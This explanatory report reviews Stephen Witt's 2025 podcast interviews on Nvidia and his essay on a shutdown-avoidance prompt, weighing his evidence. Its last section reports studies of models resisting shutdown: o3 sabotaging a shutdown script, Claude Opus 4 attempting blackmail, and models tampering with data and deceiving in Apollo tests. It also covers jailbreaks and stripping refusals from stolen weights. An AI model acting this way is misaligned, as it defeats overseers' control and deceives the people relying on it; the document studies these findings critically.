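# Stephen Witt's 2025 podcast interviews on The Thinking Machine, Nvidia and AI risk

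## Who is Stephen Witt, and which podcasts interviewed him in 2025?

Stephen Witt (born 1979) is an American journalist who writes about technology, often for *The New Yorker*. He is best known for his work on Nvidia, whose chips run most of today's artificial intelligence, and on Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company in 1993 and has been its only chief executive. In April 2025 Witt published *The Thinking Machine*, a book about Huang and Nvidia, and in October he published an essay in *The New York Times* on how AI might cause a catastrophe. At least a dozen podcasts and radio programs interviewed him that year, and their questions changed considerably between spring and autumn.

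Witt's first book, *How Music Got Free* (2015), is a history of the mp3 file and music piracy. Davies (2025) said in *The man behind the AI revolution*, on Texas Public Radio, that it was a finalist for the Financial Times business book award and later became a documentary for Paramount Plus. Witt then profiled Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in *The New Yorker* ("How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering the A.I. Revolution"). He followed the profile with *The Thinking Machine*, a history of Nvidia in the form of a biography of Huang. It won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award for 2025, and *The Economist* put it among the best books of the year.

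Witt has said he did a couple of hundred hours of interviews for the book, of which perhaps 1 percent reached the page. Some were with Huang, who apparently did not always know what he had agreed to. Modern CTO's *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company* promised its audience the story of how Witt "lied his way into six interviews" with him.

Witt published two shorter pieces in autumn 2025 that matter for the later podcasts. One was a *New Yorker* article on data centers, the buildings full of networked computers where companies train and run AI. The other was "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World" (a prompt is the instruction a user gives to an AI system). The *Times* published it on 10 October as a guest essay, its term for an opinion piece by an outside writer. Witt has since become somewhat critical of Huang, his old subject. In another *Times* opinion essay, in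 November 2026, he suggested that Huang's displays of generosity were performative, and Elon Musk attacked Witt for it on X.

### Chips and neural networks

Nearly every one of these interviews rests on the same piece of technical history, so it helps to have the terms first.

A neural network is software made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Engineers call the connection strengths weights, and the weights hold whatever the network has learned. Training sets these weights, so no programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows. A program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this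 with new examples millions of times.

Almost all of this is multiplication and addition, and many of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a graphics processing unit, or GPU, can do them at the same time. Nvidia first sold GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, which also requires many small calculations at once. Witt told Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk (2026), that about 3 percent of the silicon on a classic Intel processor is active at each pulse, or clock cycle, compared with 30 or 40 percent on an Nvidia chip. These are round numbers from a conversation, not benchmark results. But programs for parallel hardware are much harder to write.

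In the early 2000s, some scientists with heavy computing needs, such as those in medical imaging, began to hack the video game software to get at these circuits. Huang responded with CUDA, a free platform that lets researchers program the chips directly. It lost money for years. Witt told Roberts that neural network researchers were among CUDA's smallest and poorest users and that their own field had mostly given up on them: the standard AI textbook on his shelf, from 2011, gives neural networks about 16 of its 1,100 pages.

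In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto trained a neural network in his bedroom on two Nvidia gaming cards that together cost about $1,000. His system, AlexNet, identified the contents of images more accurately than any earlier program, and AI researchers turned to Nvidia's hardware as a result. According to Witt, neural networks had lacked the computing power that the gaming cards supplied.

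Witt has said that without Nvidia, AI would be about ten years behind where it is. Nobody can test that, and another maker of parallel chips might have filled the gap sooner. The narrower claim that Nvidia helped create the AI boom, and did not merely profit from it, is easier to defend. Nvidia spent heavily on scientific computing despite Wall Street's objections, aiming to open up some new branch of science without knowing which one. It also aimed to keep its customers, because scientists who had learned to work in CUDA had a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

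### Spring: a company and its founder

The interviews from April to June 2025 were part of the book's launch. The fullest record of them is the transcript of WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an episode of *The New Yorker Radio Hour* in which the magazine's editor, David Remnick, interviewed Witt. Remnick was more interested in the United States and China than in business. They discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese AI model whose efficiency set off a $600 billion fall in Nvidia's market value in January; robots that wash dishes; and Taiwan's fear of losing its place as the maker of Nvidia's chips.

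The discussion of robots led to the dangers of AI. Remnick asked which jobs would disappear, and Witt answered, "All of them", with a possible exception for live theater. He added that the question had split the AI community. Remnick then brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn the public about AI. Witt said Hinton thinks "we are in big trouble", while Huang thinks arguing against AI is as pointless as arguing against electricity. He said Huang was winning, and that Huang had lost his temper when Witt kept pressing him.

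Neither man explained what the trouble was. Remnick seems to have thought Hinton feared the world without work that Witt had just described, which is only part of what Hinton warns about. A listener would have learned that two eminent people disagreed, but not how an AI system might do mass harm.

Judging by how they billed their episodes, the other spring hosts focused more on the company. Davies invited Witt onto *The Source*, a call-in program, the week after President Trump's tariff announcement shook the stock market, and asked how a firm that began in a Denny's restaurant had risen so far. Andy Cross and Jose Najarro, of an investment advice company, interviewed him for Motley Fool Money's *Inside Nvidia's “Thinking Machine”* (2025). Emma Cosgrove, a reporter at *Business Insider*, interviewed him on C-SPAN's *After Words* about the company, its founder and the development of its microchip.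 Rufus Griscom's episode, The Next Big Idea's *NVIDIA*, was about Huang's path from immigrant dishwasher to chief executive.

By June, the interviews had shifted to Huang's character. The Point Blank Show's *Stephen Witt on the cult of Nvidia and its charismatic founder* (2025) discussed a "neurotic" leader who fears bankruptcy at the height of his success yet rarely fires anyone. TWiT's *Intelligent with Two G's* (2025), an episode of *Intelligent Machines*, covered a 20-minute tirade that Huang directed at Witt while Huang's press staff sat frozen. It also covered the $30,000 price of an Nvidia H100 chip, orders for hundreds of thousands of them at a time, and a $50 billion supercomputer in Texas.

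These details may not all be reliable. TWiT's summary of the conversation, *Inside Jensen Huang's NVIDIA Empire*, is labeled "AI-created, human-edited", so its quotations may not be exact. Witt's figures also vary. In the TWiT summary, Nvidia was one of 70 companies competing in the graphics market in the 1990s, but nine months later Witt told Roberts there were 30 or 40. Witt made the same complaint about Huang, telling Roberts that Huang's anecdotes are good but that the details "tend to shift around a bit over time".

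Witt also discussed Nvidia with Josh Tyson and Robb Wilson in UX Magazine's *NVIDIA*, an interview about the history of AI and what simulated worlds could do for businesses. The magazine's page has no date, but the interview is most likely from summer or early autumn 2025. The magazine's editors wrote that Nvidia had recently reached a value of $4 trillion, which first happened in July 2025, and the company passed $5 trillion at the end of October.

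### Autumn: the essay sets the subject

Three shows interviewed Witt within two weeks in November, a month after the *Times* essay, and each host wanted something different from him.

Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, interviewed Witt on *Offline with Jon Favreau* for an hour and nine minutes, one of Witt's longest conversations of the year. Favreau wanted to know whether AI was a bubble about to burst or a permanent change to society. Crooked Media's *Is AI Too Big to Fail or Too Dangerous to Succeed?* (2025) presents Witt's essay as a "dire warning". The two men also discussed young people's habits with chatbots and the data centers spreading across American towns and propping up the economy. They apparently ended up more hopeful than the episode's title suggests.

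Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, had a narrower purpose. He asked Witt to take listeners through the essay, and the Ralph Nader Radio Hour episode, *The AI Prompt That Could End the World*, shares the essay's title. The rest of the program covered that week's elections. The show introduced Witt as a "New York Times tech reporter", but he is a freelance journalist, as Lichtenberg (2025) notes in *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, a December *Fortune* article. The mistake matters a little because a listener could take the essay for the newspaper's own reporting when it was one contributor's opinion.

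The title of Oz Woloshyn's TechStuff interview, *Will NVIDIA Save or Ruin the World?* (2025), suggests catastrophe, but much of the announced content repeats the spring material, from the sketch on a Denny's napkin to Nvidia's rise to become the most valuable public company in the world. The new topic was why data center owners are so secretive about their facilities, which Witt had just written about for *The New Yorker*.

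After November, podcasts covered both Nvidia's rise and AI risk. London Futurists' *Jensen Huang and the zero billion dollar market, with Stephen Witt* (2025) returned to the first subject; its title refers to Huang's willingness to build products, above all CUDA, for customers who did not yet exist. On the Canadian podcast Machines Like Us, Taylor Owen discussed both the biography and Witt's warning about AI. He began with Witt's finding that Huang sees "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and asked whether the public should worry about that. In December, *The New Yorker Radio Hour* repeated its April conversation as *The company behind the AI boom* (2025), so its audience heard Witt discuss job loss and Hinton two months after he had published something much darker.

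The April transcript suggests that Witt was worried about AI risk before he wrote the essay and did not change his mind between the interviews. He told Remnick then that he had raised the risks with Huang in every interview because he thought the question was so important. The hosts were discussing his business biography in spring and his essay about the end of the world in November.

The table gives the 2025 interviews in order. "Unconfirmed" means that a transcript may exist.

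| Show | Host or interviewer | Date in 2025 | Length | Main subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker Radio Hour | David Remnick | 4 April; again in December | Not stated | Nvidia, China, jobs, Huang against Hinton | Yes, from WNYC Studios |
| *The Source*, Texas Public Radio | Davies | 8 April (scheduled recording) | Not stated | Nvidia's rise | None shown |
| Motley Fool Money | Andy Cross, Jose Najarro | 19 April | 29:58 | Nvidia and Huang, for investors | Unconfirmed |
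| *After Words*, C-SPAN | Emma Cosgrove | 27 April (podcast) | 1:03:26 | The company, its founder and its chip | Unconfirmed |
| The Next Big Idea | Rufus Griscom | May | 1:20:51 | Huang's life and his bet on AI | Unconfirmed |
| *Intelligent Machines*, TWiT | Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis, Paris Martineau | June (summary dated 13 June) | Not stated | Huang's temper, CUDA, the chip business | Unconfirmed; edited summary |
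| The Point Blank Show | Not named | 14 June | 50:16 | Huang as a leader | None shown |
| UX Magazine | Josh Tyson, Robb Wilson | Probably July to October | Not stated | History of AI, simulation | None shown |
| Offline with Jon Favreau | Jon Favreau | 1 November | 1:08:45 | The essay, the AI bubble, data centers | By email request |
| The Ralph Nader Radio Hour | Ralph Nader | 8 November | Not stated | The essay | Unconfirmed |
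| TechStuff | Oz Woloshyn | 12 November | Not stated | Nvidia's rise, secrecy of data centers | Unconfirmed |
| London Futurists | Calum Chace, David Wood | 16 December | 45 min | Nvidia's rise | Unconfirmed |
| Machines Like Us | Taylor Owen | 30 December | 53 min | Huang's view of superintelligence | None shown |

Witt went on giving interviews about the book in 2026, among them *Modern CTO*, *EconTalk* and *Technovation*.

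## How does Witt connect Nvidia's chips to the dangers of AI?

Witt argues that neural networks had always lacked computing power, that Nvidia supplied it, and that AI companies now buy ever more of it without knowing what the resulting systems will be able to do, some of which could be dangerous. His argument about Nvidia's role is much stronger than his argument about the danger. He made the full case most thoroughly in November 2025, in a 36-minute interview with Oz Woloshyn for TechStuff's *The Story* (2025) that covered everything from gaming cards to the end of the world.

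### From two gaming cards to 200,000

Witt's argument starts with AlexNet, which he compared on *The New Yorker Radio Hour* to the Wright brothers' airplane. In his telling, one man, Alex Krizhevsky, built it in his bedroom, but Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits much of the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student who later co-founded OpenAI. Sutskever expected neural networks to improve as they got more data, and in 2009 Fei-Fei Li's team had finished ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs far larger than any before it. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for a smaller image network, and Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network at his parents' house, with each run taking five or six days. Almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all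 of them did afterwards.

Witt told Woloshyn that everything since then has been a repeated application of what Krizhevsky found. Companies went from two graphics cards to 200,000 or more, and he said they planned to reach two million and then twenty million. The rise from two to 200,000 is a 100,000-fold increase in 13 years, or one doubling about every nine months. At that pace, reaching twenty million would take about five more years.

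The number of chips rose by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which understates the growth in computing power because each chip also got faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a system, at a factor of 4.5 a year. If both figures are roughly right, faster chips and longer training runs together contributed a further factor of nearly two each year.

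Witt also said that training an AI takes ten trillion trillion calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), more than the number of observable stars. A computer doing a billion calculations a second would need about 300 million years to finish. Witt's figure is probably low for the largest systems of 2025. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about a million billion low-precision calculations a second at its peak. At a third of that speed, 200,000 H100s would finish in about two days, but companies train their biggest models for weeks or months.

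Witt connects all this computing to danger through the ways AI systems surprise their developers. The man who ran the launch of ChatGPT told him that the first place to send it much traffic was a Japanese board on Reddit, a discussion site. The man was astonished because he had no idea the program could speak Japanese. Witt concluded that developers often learn what a system can do only by trying it.

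This anecdote is secondhand, and the skill it describes is harmless and not very mysterious, since the program had almost certainly trained on Japanese text. It also doesn't show that extra chips produced the ability. But the people in charge of the launch had apparently not found it, though anyone at OpenAI could have done so by typing one question in Japanese, and a rarer and more harmful ability would be easier to miss.

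### Would AI be ten years behind without Nvidia?

The best support for Witt's ten-year figure is how long neural networks lacked suitable hardware. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each weight, in 1963, and others reinvented it twice. By 1989, they had most of the other components of modern neural networks. But ordinary processors were bad at the arithmetic, and the special neural network chips of the early 1990s cost too much to develop without a consumer market. Video gamers later provided that market for GPUs. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats with a system that did the same task a year later on two processor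 cores and four GPUs.

That is a huge gain, equivalent to about 4,000 processor cores for each GPU, but it falls well short of Witt's claim that Nvidia's hardware made neural networks learn "a million times faster". Some of the improvement may also have come from better programming.

Other evidence suggests a shorter delay. Researchers were already running neural networks on graphics chips in 2004, three years before Nvidia released CUDA. Nvidia's competitor ATI, which later became part of AMD, had also begun adapting its GPUs for general computing, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In TWiT's summary, Witt quotes Nvidia's own view that AMD can design the silicon just as well. Nvidia's advantage was its software and its patience with scientists. No chip could have produced AlexNet before ImageNet existed. As Hsu puts it, the networks, the data and the GPUs each needed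 the others.

Witt has considered at least one other cause of delay. On Modern CTO, he described how Paul Werbos, who proposed using backpropagation for neural networks in the 1970s, took the idea to Marvin Minsky at MIT, who screamed at him and threw him out. Witt said AI might be ten years ahead otherwise. He then changed his mind, reasoning that the missing piece was computing power, and said Huang "put us ten years ahead". He gave the same round number for two different causes within a minute, so it is probably a figure of speech.

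A better estimate would require knowing how close ATI or anyone else was to a platform that scientists with little money could use, and whether those scientists would have adopted it. Hooker warns that such counterfactuals are hard to model. A delay of several years seems plausible. Its exact length matters little to the argument about danger, which requires only that computing power was the bottleneck.

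### Will more chips keep making AI better?

Witt told Woloshyn that for 13 or 14 years, putting more microchips in "the barn", his term for a data center, has produced better AI. People call this a scaling law, but nothing in physics requires it and nobody is entirely sure why it works. Witt expects the gains to level off at some point, as most growth does, but he said, "We're not there yet." AI was still improving quickly a year later.

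One objection is that better software might deserve the credit. An earlier estimate was that improved algorithms let language models in 2023 reach the same performance with 22,000 times fewer calculations than in 2012. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, the improvements they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

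Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as models grow. Developers moved from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. They also found a better way to divide computing between a larger network and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these changes account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They tested networks with at most 29 million weights, far smaller than commercial ones, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. Still, the result supports Witt's view, because much of what looked like progress in software was available only to people with a lot of hardware.

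Nvidia's chips also influenced which software people wrote. A Transformer does its work in large, regular blocks of multiplication, which GPUs handle very well, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this brought Transformers more tools, bigger experiments and more investment. Designs that suited GPUs less well suffered. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were meant to fix some weaknesses in image recognition and run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

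Progress may not always depend on more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms favored large scale, and includes an extreme model in which AI stops improving once computing power stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers may have developed such algorithms because their hardware kept growing, and might have looked for different ones if the supply of chips had been fixed. If AI systems become good enough at research to improve their own algorithms, capabilities could keep rising without new hardware, a possibility that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a software feedback loop.

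### Inside the data centers

An ordinary data center used to be a single building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, but the new ones can be as large as dozens of football fields, according to Fortune (2026). Witt visited one owned by Microsoft in a farming community he could not name. A dilapidated shed with rusted cars in the driveway stood across the street. He passed three vehicle checkpoints, signed a stack of nondisclosure agreements and put on safety equipment. The data center was a concrete barn full of identical racks, pipes and cables.

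He then talked his way into the control room, where a technician showed him the building's power use rising when the chips did their multiplications together and falling when they wrote the results to a file. Witt said the network got a little smarter with every pulse.

Witt also gives other examples from his visits of how rushed the industry is. A Microsoft technician spent New Year's Eve installing Nvidia chips so that customers could use them the next day. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, once chartered a private jet to deliver a $40 part. Its data center was so loud that Witt could not hear himself think.

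The file is tiny compared with the building. Witt guessed that a leading model has about a trillion weights, which he also loosely called neurons, and said they would fit on a hard drive the size of a candy bar. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which a pocket-sized drive can hold. Anyone who copied the file would have the trained model without paying for the enormous training run.

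Witt thinks an AI model is more likely to be stolen by a government, perhaps China's, than by burglars. A thief would need expensive chips to run such a large model, which is another reason to expect a well-funded one. Data center operators therefore keep the locations of their sites secret where they can, although some are now too big to hide. Secrecy is less useful against a spy who copies the model over a network.

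In the interview, Witt treated the theft of model weights mainly as corporate espionage, though it is also a safety problem. A company can monitor how customers use its model and block some requests, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model to drop its refusals.

### A crash and a catastrophe are different risks

Woloshyn asked Witt what could bring Nvidia down, and he named three things. One was competition. Nvidia earns gross margins of 70 or 80 percent on some chips, Google has built its own alternative, and Chinese firms may build a cheaper one. Intel once had at least 90 percent of its market but lost its lead. Another was a more efficient way to train AI, perhaps one that needs a thousand times fewer calculations. The last was a plateau, where adding more chips no longer makes AI much better.

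All three would hurt Nvidia's shareholders, but they would affect safety quite differently. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if it runs on Google's chips. Cheaper training could make matters worse, because more people could afford to build such a model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the concern that if dangerous abilities come to need less computing power, governments may be unable to monitor all the relevant hardware. Only the plateau would probably reduce both Nvidia's value and the danger from AI.

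The interviews tend to mix these risks together. Crooked Media's episode title combines both in one question. Witt wrote in *The New Yorker* that Nvidia has to succeed if Americans want to retire comfortably. He told Woloshyn that Nvidia and Microsoft make up 15 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and many Americans hold their retirement savings in funds that track it. If both stocks lost half their value and the others stayed the same, the index would fall by about 7.5 percent. A real crash would spread further, since other companies have also invested heavily in AI.

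Some of those bets depend on Nvidia's own money. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave, and Semafor reported in August 2025 that critics were asking whether CoreWeave was using the investment to buy Nvidia's chips. In January 2026 Nvidia invested another $2 billion to help CoreWeave build 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Fortune (2026) noted that CoreWeave already had $14 billion of debt. If customers for AI arrive later than planned, lenders and suppliers could all lose money at once. Witt told Lichtenberg in December 2025 that everything depends on the timing of cash flows, and that a temporary crash might already be starting.

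Witt thinks investors could lose a lot of money even as the technology keeps working. He told Woloshyn that some companies had already spent fortunes on AI systems that failed. A crash might slow construction of new data centers, but it would not erase the models companies have already trained.

### From capability to harm

AI systems can do more partly because they have more computing power. Whether they do harm depends on how developers train them, who can use them, what equipment they can operate and who monitors them. Nvidia controls none of these. It sells chips to companies such as Microsoft, which rent them to labs such as OpenAI, and the same chips could train a model that finds new drugs or one that helps a terrorist.

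Witt fills this gap with claims about the labs. Developers fine-tune a model, or train it a second time, so that it refuses dangerous requests, but he says it keeps the underlying ability. Before release, the developers have a version that will do anything they ask, and someone might misuse it. Companies also plan to let AI agents operate real-world systems. His two main examples, neither of which has much to do with Nvidia in particular, are an agent told to avoid being turned off no matter what and a model that helps design a lethal virus.

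He also told TechStuff that there is "functionally no regulation at all" and that competition between labs, and with China, keeps anyone from slowing down. His claim about regulation was too strong even then, since the European Union's AI Act already placed duties on the makers of large models. When Woloshyn asked whether he had heard of any safeguards that reassured him, Witt said no. He expects people to recognize the danger only after a big accident.

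Witt did not say how likely such an accident is, how much each increase in computing power raises that likelihood, or what Nvidia should do. If advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers, governments could try to limit the danger by tracking or restricting those chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* calls control of computing power a central lever for governing AI, and notes that restrictions might also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Witt did not bring up chip controls with Woloshyn, although his history of Nvidia is a good argument for considering them.

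## What is the prompt that Witt says could end the world, and how good is his evidence?

The prompt tells an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, to avoid being turned off at any cost. In *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, Witt (2025) argued that an agent given this order might lie to people, outwit them and perhaps kill them. Nobody has run that experiment, so Witt inferred the outcome from separate tests of chatbot filters, deception and technical skill. The tests are more reliable than the inference he drew from them. AI also improved faster than he forecast.

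### Three versions of the prompt

In the essay, Witt imagines "some lunatic" using the prompt within one to three years to tell a leading AI that its "only goal is to avoid being turned off" and that this is its "sole measure of success". He took the second phrase from a test by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that checks AI models for deception, so the wording connects his scenario to something Apollo had measured.

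On TechStuff a month later, the order was to "do anything you can to avoid being turned off", with no mention of measuring success. Witt said it was hard to know what would follow, but the AI might secure its own power supply, blackmail people or attack anyone who tried to switch it off. Crooked Media mentioned the prompt in its summary of the *Offline* interview but did not quote it.

On Ralph Nader's program, Witt attributed the worry about the shutdown prompt to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whom Witt calls the most-cited researcher alive. In the essay, however, Bengio's fear is that an AI will engineer a lethal pathogen, and Witt introduces the shutdown prompt as his own idea: "I imagined a scenario". A listener will naturally take Bengio's worry more seriously than a journalist's thought experiment.

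Bengio may well share the concern. On the World Economic Forum's podcast *Radio Davos*, he compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger, which may or may not grow into a dangerous adult. But his timeline is later than Witt's. Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that major risks could start to appear in five to ten years, possibly sooner.

### Can an AI acquire a survival instinct by accident?

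Witt does not think AI systems fear death as animals do. He told Woloshyn that humans descend from more than 500 million years of creatures that killed to survive, while an AI has lived through no mass extinctions and has no children to protect. He worries that people might introduce something like a survival instinct without meaning to, and that the result "might be unstoppable".

Witt conflates a prompt with an instinct acquired in training. A prompt gives an AI a goal for one session, while an instinct would affect everything the AI did, even if no lunatic prompted it. An AI could also resist shutdown without either one. It can't finish a job after someone turns it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

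Witt's essay cites no test in which a model faced shutdown, although two groups had published such tests earlier in 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Anthropic had models handle email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, though Anthropic had deliberately designed the scenario to leave few other options.

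These results support Witt's worry more directly than the ones he used, and nobody in either test told the model that survival was its only goal. But the tests were short and artificial, and editing one script is much easier than keeping a power station running against its owners' wishes.

### The virus and the "lab leak"

The catastrophe Witt describes in the essay is biological. When he spoke to Bengio in 2024, Bengio was losing sleep over the idea that an AI would create a kind of super-coronavirus to eliminate humanity. On TechStuff, Witt described a scenario in which a person with an "apocalyptic mindset" uses an AI to make a virus that kills perhaps 99 percent of those infected.

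The two scenarios need different evidence. Bengio's requires an AI that pursues a destructive goal of its own, while a murderous user needs only an obedient AI with enough knowledge. Tests of deception and the shutdown prompt therefore have little bearing on the murderous user scenario.

Witt's main evidence for the biological threat is a September 2025 report from Stanford scientists who had used AI to design a virus that infects bacteria. They hoped to use such viruses to treat *E. coli* infections. This was a real advance, but the scientists wanted a harmless result, had a laboratory and used a specialized model trained on genetic sequences. The experiment did not test whether a chatbot could help an amateur make something that infects people.

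Witt nevertheless writes that Bengio's pathogen is "no longer a hypothetical". He also says that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, can "design novel forms of life", but the essay's only example is the Stanford virus, which did not come from GPT-5.

His other evidence is OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, in which the company rated the biological risk as high. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Witt concludes that "even OpenAI seems to agree" about the threat to life on Earth. That goes well beyond what OpenAI wrote, though a company doesn't usually label its own product high-risk for no reason.

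The "lab leak" involves a model's obedient pre-release version, which researchers call helpful-only. Witt said on TechStuff that he feared someone would get hold of such a model, ask it for a virus and connect it to software that can act.

The essay also gives a stranger version from Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's director. In it, a deceptive model takes control of another AI inside the lab. AIs then build smarter AIs, faster and faster, until the developers face one that does not share their values and is too powerful to control.

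Part of that loop now exists. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. METR published the study with heavy redactions, so outsiders can't check all of it. Faster research leaves less time to notice a dangerous model, but it is not evidence that one model has taken control of another.

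Witt raises smaller dangers too. He told Woloshyn that people might make themselves "redundant", a milder version of his prediction in the spring that every job would disappear. He also told her that AI was probably making him a worse writer and thinker, and he has warned elsewhere that chatbots could manipulate their users for profit. In the essay, Rune Kvist, who insures companies against AI failures, describes a client that uses AI to screen job applicants and could discriminate on an enormous scale. These harms are easier to believe than the end of the world because none of them requires a superintelligent machine or a lunatic, but they get much less space in the essay.

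### How often did the models deceive?

The essay argues that the shutdown prompt is dangerous because people can get around the filters, models sometimes lie, and models are becoming able to carry out long projects. Leonard Tang, whose start-up Haize Labs tests AI models for developers, repeatedly got chatbots to produce material that their makers had tried to block.

The evidence about lying comes from Hobbhahn, who gives a model conflicting goals and reads the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In one test, the model advised the chief executive of an invented company that had climate targets but also wanted to maximize profit. Apollo gave the model a fictional database of suppliers and their carbon emissions. In between 1 and 5 percent of cases, the model tampered with the climate data to push the executive toward one goal or the other. Sometimes it stated plainly in its written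 reasoning that it would have to "fudge the numbers".

The test is useful because it found deception without a malicious user. Hobbhahn thinks ordinary training may be the cause. Developers reward models for answers that sound competent, so a model that can't satisfy both goals may cheat to produce such an answer.

Two higher figures come from GPT-5. When Hobbhahn told it that a certain goal was its sole measure of success, its deception rate rose above 20 percent in one evaluation. A pre-release, helpful-only version deceived in almost 30 percent of Apollo's standard tests. Hobbhahn said that this version had hardly learned to say "I don't know", so some of its deception may have been bluffing when it had no answer.

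Witt then writes that Hobbhahn's work suggested an AI given Witt's own prompt, which tells it to avoid being turned off, would lie about 20 percent of the time. But Hobbhahn measured that rate with a different goal. A model told to make a supplier look profitable has an obvious reason to alter figures, while a model told to stay on has nothing to lie about until somebody tries to turn it off. At that point it might lie much more than 20 percent of the time. The true rate for Witt's prompt could therefore be higher or lower than Apollo's number.

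Witt also does not say whether the 1 to 5 percent and the 20 percent came from the same task and model. If they did not, the difference could have causes other than the wording.

Another difficulty is that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Hobbhahn watched Anthropic's Claude reason about why it had received such an artificial task and conclude that the task "seems like a test of ethical behavior". Witt wrongly says the technical term for good behavior under observation is "sycophancy", which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are mistaken. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

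The mistake hides a real problem, which is that Apollo's rates may be too low or too high for ordinary use. They are too low if models behave better when they recognize a test. But a model might also treat an absurd scenario as fiction and play the villain, which would make the rates too high. Reading the model's reasoning helps, as it did with Claude, but only when the test comes up in the reasoning.

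### From a lie to a plan

An AI can put a lie in a spreadsheet in seconds, but to stay on for months while people try to turn it off, it would need money, computers and some way to hide, and it would have to keep making good decisions as its opponents responded. Witt uses METR's measurements of time horizons to argue from the first ability to the second.

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success under the usual calculation is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*). The exponent *b* determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

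GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, compared with one hour and 32 minutes for o3, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). At an 80 percent chance of success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.8. On that curve, it would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fewer than a tenth of 40-hour ones.

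Averages like these hide a lot of variation. GPT-5 took only about an hour to build a program that identified primates from their calls, a job that METR estimated would take an engineer six hours. The older o3 never managed it. No AI at that time had solved a puzzle about reconstructing a mathematical function, though a skilled person can do it in 20 minutes.

Sydney Von Arx, a METR researcher, told Witt that the puzzle was so hard because one mistake ruins it, whereas in most of METR's other tasks "you can't get stuck". This is a bigger problem for Witt's argument than he seems to notice, because evading shutdown is surely more like the puzzle. An AI can retry a failed software task, but a failed escape would alert the people who can cut its power.

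Witt writes that an AI capable of research projects lasting weeks or months "would find some way to succeed". No result in the essay supports this. METR's tasks do not include opponents, and a 50 percent success rate means the model fails as often as it succeeds.

Later evidence also suggests that skill at software doesn't fully carry over to other work. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning against human opponents probably depends more on this sort of judgment than on writing code.

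Witt ends by comparing AI to nuclear fission in 1939. He says an AI "definitely could" wipe out humanity if it had a pathogen laboratory, the wrong safety rules and "enough intelligence". His claim depends mostly on the last condition, and "enough intelligence" could mean whatever amount the task requires. Physicists in 1939 could measure the neutrons that a splitting atom released and work out whether a chain reaction was possible, but nobody can do a similar calculation for Witt's scenario.

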